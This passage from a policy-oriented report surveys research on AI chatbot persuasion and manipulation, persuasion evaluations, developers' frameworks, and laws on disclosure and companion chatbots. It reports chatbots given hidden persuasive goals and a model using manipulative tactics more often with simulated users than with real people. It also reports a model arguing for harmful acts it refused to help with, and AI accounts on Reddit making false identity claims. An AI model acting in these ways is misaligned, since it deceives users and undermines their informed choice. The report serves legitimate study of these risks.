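| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time, so the search page had almost no influence. The chatbot had a lot of influence when it actively recommended the sponsored books, and telling people about the sponsorship made no statistically significant difference. Concealment reduced the chatbot's influence, as it may have done with basic income, but the chatbot still had much more influence than the search page.

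Hidden steering worked much better for books than for basic income because every shopper had asked for a recommendation, so everyone received the message. Shoppers also had no earlier choice to defend, whereas the assistant in the political experiment argued against what people already thought.

The stakes were also low. The book was free, and only about a third of participants kept it when Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 instead. People steered by the chatbot were about as likely to keep their book as people who had used the search page. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who wanted to keep their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can redirect a choice someone hardly cares about. That is enough to be useful to a bookseller, but it is little evidence that a chatbot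 could change someone's choice of car or pension.

People ask chatbots about politics much less often. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* analysed data that Claude's maker, Anthropic, released on conversations from April and May 2026. Politics made up about half a percent of US conversations, the same share as home furnishing, and only 3 percent of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In states that held primary elections in May, politics' share of conversations rose by about 20 percent.

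Later Anthropic figures, cited by Velez and colleagues, cover the last week of September, about five weeks before the midterms. Conversations about elections or voting made up 0.51 percent of US conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01 percent. A broader category that includes public policy and social issues made up 5.75 percent. At these average rates, someone who has ten conversations a week would have one about elections or voting roughly every 20 weeks and one in the broader category roughly every 12 days. Claude's users may differ from those of other chatbots, and the most politically engaged users probably account for many of these conversations.

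Velez and colleagues expect such people to be hard to persuade. That is probably true of their views on abortion or the president, but less so when they ask a chatbot about a contest because they know little about it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who wanted to keep a Republican from winning the Los Angeles mayoral race but was torn over how to vote. She asked Claude for help, and it advised her to support the incumbent instead of a member of the City Council. As with canvassing, such advice should matter most when party labels don't settle the choice.

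## Testing AI systems for sustained influence

Developers have to judge how persuasive a new model is before releasing it, when nobody has had months to use it. Most tests therefore last a few minutes. They can show that a model can change someone's opinion, or that it will try to, but not how talking with it every day affects a person.

### Current tests

Most trials with real people consist of a single session. When Chen and colleagues compared leading models, the typical participant typed only 68 words and rated the policy immediately afterwards. Such a trial can show that a model changes stated opinions and which models do so most, but not whether people would have the conversation without payment, how long the effect lasts or what a tenth conversation would add.

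Testing with simulated listeners costs less than testing with people. A second language model plays the person, so researchers can run thousands of conversations on dangerous subjects without exposing anyone to them. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, for example, one model tries to get another to donate money. The weakness of this method is that a change in the model's responses may not predict a change in a person's views.

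An AI persuader may also behave differently with simulated people than with real ones. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemini 3 Pro to use manipulative tactics. It used them in 64.5 percent of its replies to simulated users and 30.3 percent of those to real people. The comparison is rough, because the researchers could give the model more aggressive instructions when no real person would read the replies.

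A third approach tests whether a model attempts to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) built the Attempt to Persuade Eval from 600 statements, ranging from harmless opinions to calls for mass murder. They instruct a model to convince a user of each statement. A second model plays a sceptical user, and a third classifies each reply as an attempt to persuade or not.

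Every model the researchers tested argued for the harmless statements. On the 100 most harmful ones, GPT-4o attempted persuasion 59 times, although it refused every time the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion in around 30 percent of cases, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini almost always refused. Developers have since replaced these models, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that GPT-4o's safeguards against helping with a harmful act did not reliably stop it from arguing for that act.

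The automated judge agreed with human labels on 84 percent of messages, but it could not grade the strength of a persuasion attempt. When Kowal and colleagues gave it a scale with 100 levels of persuasive strength, the judge chose the right level about 2 percent of the time. The test therefore counts weak and strong attempts the same. It also uses only three rounds of conversation, because attempts became rarer as longer conversations drifted off the subject. Since the model is explicitly instructed to persuade, the test can't show whether it would start pursuing a goal of its own over several weeks.

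### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, also ran nine human experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave their view of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two invented health supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

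- **Cards:** participants read short arguments that favoured one option.
- **Hidden goal:** Gemini 3 Pro argued for one option without revealing its aim. Its instructions told it not to deceive people or invent information.
- **Manipulation:** the model had the same kind of hidden goal, plus instructions to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again and decided whether to act on it, for example by giving up part of their bonus. The table shows percentages calculated from the study's counts. "Changed side" covers only people who began on the opposite side from the cards or chatbot. An asterisk marks a difference from the cards that could easily be due to chance.

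| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed side, public policy | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Changed side, investment | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Changed side, health supplement | 46 | 41* | 55 |
| Donated bonus to a policy group | 12 | 15* | 15* |
| Invested bonus money | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Spent bonus on the supplement | 10 | 10* | 11* |

The study reports these results mainly as odds ratios, which can make effects sound larger than they are. The manipulative chatbot multiplied the odds of changing sides on investment by 3.4, but the share of participants who did so less than doubled, from 35 to 65 percent.

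The cards argue for the same side as the chatbot, so the differences in the table show how much a chatbot adds to one-sided reading. The full effect of the conversation could be larger. This matters most for health, where the cards looked like customer reviews and were unusually persuasive. People also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable there, so the small differences for health don't establish that people resist manipulation about it.

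In the policy experiments, instructing the model to manipulate people raised the share of its replies with a manipulative tactic from 8.8 to 30.3 percent but did not detectably make it more persuasive. Counting tactics in transcripts is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people think and do. The counts are also uncertain because the automated judge agreed with human labels only 57 percent of the time on a set of difficult cases. People changed their views less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, but the model may have used those tactics when someone was already resisting.

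Results from one country were poor predictors of results in another. Participants in India differed detectably from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

The experiments measured everything in one session. Participants could not leave the browser window, because the researchers had invented the charities and products and did not want anyone to look them up. Someone choosing a real investment could check the chatbot's claims or ask a friend.

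### Developers' frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards they require. The first version included persuasion. Its highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their interests, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, tracks only biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI now addresses persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

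The last criterion is a poor fit for sustained influence. An effect that builds over months is not instantaneous, so it would qualify only if people could not recover from it. Single-session tests can't determine that. Mowshowitz accepts that persuasion partly needs a response from society but argues that OpenAI should still study it. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

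Regulation has since revived the subject. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a sample safety framework with four main risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The same four appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet a California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

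OpenAI therefore assesses manipulation in a document written for regulators, but it still calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework because of the cybersecurity abilities of a model called Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version.

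Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, and its study of 10,101 people expands on tests it first reported under that framework. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set capability thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but not for persuasion. All three companies also have rules for how people may use their models or how the models should behave. Kowal and colleagues conclude that the harmful arguments that models produced in their test clearly broke those rules, so a written policy is weak evidence that a model will refuse.

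### A test built like a canvassing trial

The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues is the closest thing so far to a canvassing trial of a chatbot. A better test could keep much of its design but change the parts that limit the conclusions researchers can draw.

The placebo group should use the same assistant for the same length of time, but without the instruction to persuade, so that both groups have similar reasons to stay in the study. In the eight-week experiment, 81 percent of each group answered the final survey.

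The main result should be the intention-to-treat effect, which includes people who never raise a relevant subject. Laboratory estimates of how many people a message will reach can be far too high. Before their experiment, Velez and colleagues fed participants' earlier opening messages to the assistant with its hidden instruction. The assistant brought up basic income in 23 to 30 percent of these replayed conversations, compared with about 3.4 percent in actual use. Participants' earlier conversations included assigned tasks about economic data, which may explain part of the gap.

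Use of the assistant should be as voluntary as possible. Researchers could offer participants a free subscription, pay them only for surveys rather than for having ten conversations a week, and let them stop using the assistant whenever they liked. The experiment would then show whether hidden persuasion drives users away.

The surveys should seem unrelated to the assistant. The weekly surveys in the eight-week experiment included other policy questions, which helped disguise the subject, but they also asked people to rate the assistant. A separate polling organisation could ask about a dozen policies without mentioning AI. A study of election persuasion could also check turnout and party registration in the official voter lists that Velez and colleagues used to recruit participants. Petitions and donations should involve real organisations that participants can look up.

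Follow-up surveys should continue for at least six months, and researchers should commit to them before seeing the first results. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the hidden effect was so small. That was a reasonable way to save money, but it meant they could not measure how long the much larger effect of the open conversation lasted.

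Researchers could test whether the effects of persuasive conversations accumulate by randomly assigning people to have one, four or twelve of them over three months. The last conversation should fall on the same day in every group, so that differences between groups reflect the number of conversations rather than how recent they were. Another group could have its only conversation at the start, to measure how much of the effect of one conversation remains after three months.

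Researchers would need separate groups to test the effect of attachment. For the first month, some people could use a warm, relationship-seeking assistant and others a neutral one, as in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Half of each group would then hear the same arguments, while the other half discussed something unrelated. If the arguments persuaded people more when they came from the warm assistant, attachment would probably be part of the reason, though researchers would have to check that warmth had not changed the arguments.

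A test of hidden goals should likewise vary only the secrecy. Two groups would hear the same arguments at the same length, but researchers would tell only one group at the start that the assistant had instructions to argue for one side. In the eight-week experiment, the open and hidden persuasion also differed in length and timing, so researchers can't tell how much of the gap between them was due to secrecy.

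### How many people it would take

Such a test has to be large, because the effects may be small. Researchers usually want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For two equal groups and the usual 5 percent threshold, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold, the 0.84 from the 80 percent power, and *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The hidden effect in the eight-week experiment was 0.034, so detecting an effect of that size requires an *n* of 15.7 ÷ 0.00116, or roughly 13,600 people per group. Detecting an effect as large as the open conversation's, which was 0.36, would require about 120 per group.

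Measuring opinions before the experiment greatly reduces the required sample size. Most of the variation in people's final answers comes from differences that already existed, and researchers can remove the part that earlier answers predict. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of *r*, the required sample size falls from *n* to *n* × (1 − *r*²).

| Correlation between earlier and later answers | People needed per group |
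|---|---|
| No earlier measure | 13,600 |
| 0.5 | 10,200 |
| 0.7 | 6,900 |
| 0.9 | 2,600 |

One question asked once may predict later answers only moderately well. Averaging several questions, or asking them several times, reduces some of the error from careless answers and raises the correlation. Velez and colleagues adjusted for six earlier measures of each person's views on basic income, and their estimate had a standard error of 0.018. In the final survey for their social media test, which had almost the same number of people but no such adjustment, the standard error was 0.043. The questions differed, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that the earlier measures improved precision as much as having five or six times as many participants would have.

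Even with this precision, the eight-week experiment had 80 percent power only for effects of about 0.05 standard deviations or larger. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.034 would have required around 2,800 people per group at the final survey, a little over twice as many as it had.

As in canvassing, if half as many people encounter the argument, the required sample quadruples. Testing attachment also needs a large sample, because it means measuring the difference between two persuasive effects. Detecting a difference of a given size takes four times as many people in total as detecting a single effect of that size. It would therefore make sense to test attachment with open persuasion first. If a bond with the assistant raised an effect from 0.36 to 0.46 standard deviations, an experiment with four groups of about 3,100 people each could detect the increase even without earlier measures.

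### Consent and the Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion under realistic conditions by running 34 undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026, *How Far Did They Go?*). The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments between November 2024 and March 2025.

For some comments, the system inferred the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history and tailored the argument to those traits. It wrote 16 possible replies to each post, and a language model chose the one to publish. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43 percent of the comments made a false first-person claim to an identity or experience, such as a profession or a past trauma.

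The forum's users had invited counterarguments, but had not agreed to take part in an experiment, to have software profile them or to debate an AI. The researchers told the moderators only after the study had ended, and the moderators informed users in April 2025. Reddit's chief legal officer called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the draft paper disappeared from public view, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. The study also contributed little usable evidence, because the released comments do not identify which model or version of the method produced each one, so other researchers can't test whether tailoring worked.

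Velez and colleagues also hid their persuasion, but from people who had joined a study. Participants gave informed consent, knew how long the study would last and were warned that they might encounter persuasive information. They did not know the subject or that their assistant might have a hidden goal. Two universities' ethics offices judged the study exempt from full review. An alert system notified the researchers of sensitive or unsafe conversations, and in the social media test, the assistant was told to stop arguing if a user seemed distressed. That assistant argued against each person's view of basic income, so the experiment pushed people in both directions instead of promoting one policy.

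The paper doesn't describe any debriefing, where researchers tell participants what they concealed and correct any false impressions. Google DeepMind debriefed every participant in its study with a video and a written explanation, then required them to pass a quiz on both.

Debriefing conflicts with long follow-ups, because telling people that a chatbot was trying to change their minds may undo the effect that researchers want to track. Waiting six months to tell them avoids this but leaves them misled for longer. A reasonable compromise would be to ask participants at the start to consent to a study that conceals some of its aims, tell them when they will learn the rest, and choose a topic where a changed opinion is unlikely to hurt anyone. Knowing that the study conceals something could still make participants warier than ordinary users.

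Some of the most important risks can't be tested ethically on real people. Researchers can't have a chatbot try to deepen someone's delusion, isolate them from their family or recruit them to a violent group to see how well it does. Simulated users are most useful for studying these risks, because researchers can at least find out whether a model will try.

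## Rules and design choices that limit influence

Laws on chatbots usually require companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI. In experiments, this disclosure has barely reduced persuasion. Other safeguards more directly address what seems to make chatbots influential, such as hidden goals, messages full of claims, or emotional attachment. Most of these safeguards have drawbacks, and researchers have tested few of them.

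### Disclosing an AI and disclosing its goal

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-debated policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 2.0, although nearly everyone believed the label.

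*Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an earlier experiment that seemed to show the opposite. People judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI instead of a human. But an argument can change people's minds even if they think less of it, so Gallegos and colleagues' measure is better.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested labels by having 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot about a policy that a campaign was promoting. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and not to reveal this goal. One group saw no disclosure, and another saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. A third saw the same label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would argue for and that it should hide its aim.

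Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the label and the instructions. The label alone probably didn't reduce persuasion because it told people nothing new. At least 98 percent of each group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies since August 2026 to tell users when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious.

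Revealing the chatbot's goal halved its effect, but an honest campaign's disclosure might reduce the effect by less. The card told people that the chatbot had orders to hide its purpose, which would make almost anyone suspicious, and an honest campaign would have no such orders to disclose. People may also stop noticing a disclosure they see every day.

The card also made people think the campaign's methods were less acceptable and support stronger penalties for the campaign. Disclosure could therefore discourage campaigns from using persuasive chatbots at all, as well as making the chatbots less persuasive.

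Knowing a persuader's goal does not always help people resist. Warnings and labels made little difference in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, and warning people that an AI would try to change their minds did little to reduce its effect on their conspiracy beliefs. Perhaps an advocate's goal is a good reason to discount a one-sided case for a policy, whereas proof that a rumour is false is equally good whoever supplies it. No experiment has directly compared these two cases.

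A disclosure is also only as reliable as the company that writes it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. They suggest the EU's political advertising regulation as a model because it requires advertisements to name their sponsors, though it does not cover chatbots.

### Caps on speed and length

An AI that gave slower, shorter replies was no more persuasive than coached debaters, so capping both the speed and length of a chatbot's replies might remove about 30 percent of its persuasive effect. The chatbot would still be as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, and it could talk to millions of people at once.

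The cap would greatly inconvenience ordinary users. At the slowed AI's pace, a 1,000-word explanation of a medical diagnosis would take 28 minutes. Lawmakers could apply the cap only to chatbots that campaigns run, but then it would not cover a general assistant that occasionally slips in a sentence or two of argument, as in the eight-week experiment on hidden persuasion.

### Accuracy duties

Requiring chatbots to be accurate would probably make them only slightly less persuasive. Chatbots that use many facts also make more false claims, but the false claims do not seem to be what made those chatbots persuasive.

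A chatbot could pass a fact-check and still mislead people by choosing which facts to mention. For example, a chatbot arguing for rent control could accurately report how many tenants a city's law kept in their homes and how much rent they saved, but omit a study that found landlords had converted flats into condominiums.

The EU's rules on unfair commercial practices already prohibit sellers from leaving out information that a typical buyer needs for an informed decision. This works reasonably well for purchases because price, running costs and known defects matter to nearly everyone. But people who disagree about rent control also disagree about which facts matter, so a regulator who decided what a chatbot had to mention about it would be taking a side.

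Requiring chatbots to be accurate is still worthwhile because false beliefs can do harm even when they don't change anyone's vote. The requirement also protects people who ask a chatbot for facts and don't want a debate.

### Limits on attachment

Several US states now regulate how chatbots relate to children, in addition to requiring notices. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. The table shows the rules in six laws that most directly concern attachment.

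| Law | In force from | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | All users: a notice at the start and every three hours that they are not communicating with a human |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Known minors: a reminder every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human |
| Oregon's SB 1546 | January 2027 | Minors: similar reminders, limits on rewards for continued use, no simulated emotional dependence |
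| Washington's HB 2225 | January 2027 | Minors: hourly notices, no excessive praise, no discouraging breaks or promoting isolation |
| New York's S9051-B | January 2027 | Minors: no flattery, emotional appeals or claims to a relationship, and no use of personal matters from earlier sessions |
| California's SB 1119 | July 2027 | Minors: one hour a session and two hours a day by default, with memory and notifications off |

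The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) and the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, both require notices to adults. SB 243 requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human. It also requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. These provisions may prevent other harms, but the labelling experiments suggest that the notices will not make chatbots less persuasive.

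The newer laws target specific chatbot behaviour. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the Californian law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Companies must take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support or discouraging the child from taking breaks. Only a parent can change the default time limits. A company that cannot establish users' ages can apply the protections to everyone instead.

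SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's rules for minors. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it seems likely to take effect in January 2027, while the new limits start in July. California could therefore go half a year without requiring break reminders.

New York's newer law is broader. The version published by the New York State Senate (2026) covers almost any chatbot that can hold a general conversation and bans twelve features unless the company has checked that the user is an adult. Each violation can cost up to $25,000. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, which left companies little time to prepare, as LaCasse points out in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

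The evidence for these limits varies, and the ban on discouraging breaks has some of the best. Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported in 2025 that popular companion apps often responded to a goodbye by trying to make the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. In their experiments with adults, these replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. This shows that such replies can keep people talking, but not that people who stay become easier to persuade.

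Time limits have weaker support. Adults became somewhat attached to chatbots in trials that asked for only five or ten minutes a day, far less than an hour a session or the three hours before a break reminder. A limit could still help the heaviest users. The best evidence is that adults who gave up AI for 14 days became less lonely, but they stopped completely rather than keeping to a two-hour limit.

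The case for restricting memory is also uncertain. In one five-day trial, people grew close to a chatbot just as fast when it had no record of what they had told it. Memory could matter more after a year of confiding in a chatbot, and a persuader could use it in other ways, such as reminding someone of a promise.

Nearly all the new limits protect children, but the evidence comes almost entirely from trials on adults. Lawmakers have good reasons to be more cautious with children, but these laws will give a lonely 40-year-old little more than a notice. Developers could voluntarily apply the same limits to adults, but they might lose users who prefer a chatbot that flatters them.

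States can also use older laws. Eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

### Finding hidden goals

Users cannot be expected to detect hidden persuasion by themselves. When Salvi and colleagues told a chatbot to promote sponsored books, only 22 percent of shoppers noticed any bias, and 15 percent did when it was also told to hide its aim. Most people missed the bias because they suspected nothing, and those who did notice it were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting.

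Auditors can detect a chatbot's intended slant much more easily if they can read its system instructions, the text a company gives it before the user's first message. In the eight-week experiment, those instructions specified the policy and which side to argue for. But a company could instead train a preference into the model, which would leave no evidence in the instructions.

Conversation logs could reveal a preference of this kind. The assistant raised basic income in about 34 of every 1,000 conversations, too few for most users to notice a pattern. If a comparison assistant raised it in 5 of every 1,000, an auditor with a random sample of conversations from each would find the difference quickly. But the auditor would have to know which subjects to count, or search for unusual differences across hundreds of them.

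Chat logs also contain people's medical worries and marital problems. A company could remove names and let auditors run approved searches without reading whole conversations, though the auditors would then need a way to check that the logs were complete. California's SB 1119 gives independent auditors access to the documents they reasonably need, but only to assess child safety. The first audits of existing chatbots are due by January 2029, and companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

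SB 1119 also requires companies to label advertising to children and restricts it during a chat, but the restriction does not cover recommendations a child explicitly requests. Hidden steering worked very well on adults who had asked for recommendations.

### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the AI Act is the broadest ban on manipulation by AI, and it has applied since February 2025. It covers a case of manipulation only if the case meets several conditions.

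1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially by "appreciably impairing" the ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but this list does not mention loneliness. The ban also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

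The conditions exclude most of what researchers have measured. The hidden assistant in the eight-week experiment was deceptive, but the tiny shift in attitudes it caused is hard to call a harmful decision. The book chatbot changed people's decisions, but getting a different free book is not significant harm. A chatbot that tricked someone into giving up necessary medication would be a much clearer violation.

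The Act's preamble says that harm may accumulate over time, so the ban could apply to influence that builds over months. Proving such harm would still be difficult, because a regulator would have to show what one person would have decided without the chatbot, and experiments can estimate that only for a group.

The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy. The guidelines are not binding, so courts will have to decide how much impairment is "appreciable". Since August 2025, fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

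### Rules for human persuaders

Governments and professions regulated one-to-one persuasion long before chatbots. Their rules rely on facts about human persuaders that do not always hold for software.

In the United States, federal rules give people three business days to cancel many purchases they made from a seller at their door. EU law generally allows 14 days. These cooling-off periods assume that the pressure ends when the seller leaves and that the buyer can undo the result. A chatbot remains available after the sale and may be the first adviser the buyer consults about whether to cancel. A cooling-off period also can't protect voters from a chatbot's influence after they vote, because they can't take back their votes.

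A 14-day right to cancel is better suited to large purchases and donations, since the effects of AI persuasion usually fade. But much of the fading takes longer than 14 days, and the right only helps people who use it. The law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed sellers and reported in 2014 that customers rarely cancelled. A stronger version would delay payment until the person confirmed it a few days later, outside the chat.

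**Professional ethics** in counselling assume that the persuader is a trained person who has a duty to the client and can lose their licence. A chatbot has no licence, and its instructions may come from a company whose interests conflict with the user's. Lawmakers could instead place a counsellor's duty of loyalty on the company. Companies would be easier to supervise than human counsellors, who record few of their sessions, because they can keep a record of every conversation.

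**France's 2001 law on abusive sects**, the About-Picard law, made it a crime to exploit someone in a state of psychological subjection and thereby lead them to do something seriously harmful to themselves. The subjection must result from serious or repeated pressure, or from techniques likely to alter the person's judgement. Legislators considered an offence of "mental manipulation" but dropped it after churches and civil liberties groups objected that it was too vague. In 2004 a court convicted Arnaud Mussy, the leader of a small doomsday group, after a follower's suicide. A 2024 law made it an offence simply to put someone in such a state.

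The French approach has an advantage for chatbots because it concerns repeated pressure and its result, so a judge does not have to decide whether a belief is true. But it assumes an offender who knows what they are doing. A company that deliberately built a chatbot to exploit dependent users might qualify. A chatbot that drew someone into a delusion by agreeing with them for months might do as much damage without anyone at the company intending it or knowing the person was vulnerable. Product safety law fits that case better because it can hold a manufacturer responsible for an unintended defect.

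### The case against restriction

Some AI persuasion does good. Chatbots have reduced belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months, and a blanket limit on persuasion would also prevent that. There is much less evidence that they help people quit smoking, but smoking is so harmful that even a small effect would be valuable. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that governments could use chatbots to inform the public, and that people would trust these efforts less if their persuasive purpose were revealed.

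The new laws for children can prevent useful help. A counsellor using motivational interviewing with a teenager who vapes would ask how she feels about vaping and return the following week to something she had said. New York's law bans chatbots from asking unprompted questions about emotions and from using what a minor said about her health in an earlier session. In California, a chatbot may not attempt to treat a child's behavioural health unless it is a regulated medical device. Lawmakers may reasonably accept the loss of some good therapy in order to prevent bad therapy.

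Vague terms could add to that drawback. *The Rest of the West*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that Washington's law does not define "excessive praise" and that its rule about "trusted adults" may be hard to apply when a child's family is abusive. California's SB 1119 explicitly allows information about abuse and neglect. New York's law bans even opinions that a minor requests, so a chatbot could not tell a 17-year-old which of two poems it prefers.

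Manipulation is especially hard to define. In Google DeepMind's study, an automated judge and human raters often disagreed about difficult cases. Manipulative tactics also did not detectably increase persuasion about public policy in that study, so banning tactics such as guilt and false urgency would probably not reduce political influence much. A ban may still be right because these tactics are disrespectful or distressing.

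Industry is divided. A California Legislature committee's analysis of an earlier version of SB 1119 lists the California Chamber of Commerce as an opponent. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law. Support from a large company is weak evidence that a rule is well designed, because large companies can afford compliance costs that may keep out smaller competitors.

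Free speech is the most serious objection to limits on political persuasion. Persuading people is a central purpose of political speech, and a government that could restrict persuasive chatbots could use that power against its critics. Adults also have an interest in hearing arguments, including from a machine. US courts have not settled whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's output. In a 2025 case against the company Character.AI, a federal judge declined to hold at an early stage that the output was speech.

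Disclosure rules are easier to defend than limits on what a chatbot may argue. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on companies' political spending but upheld requirements to disclose who had paid for political advertisements. A rule making a campaign reveal its name and its chatbot's goal would resemble those requirements, and people would still be free to hear the chatbot's arguments.
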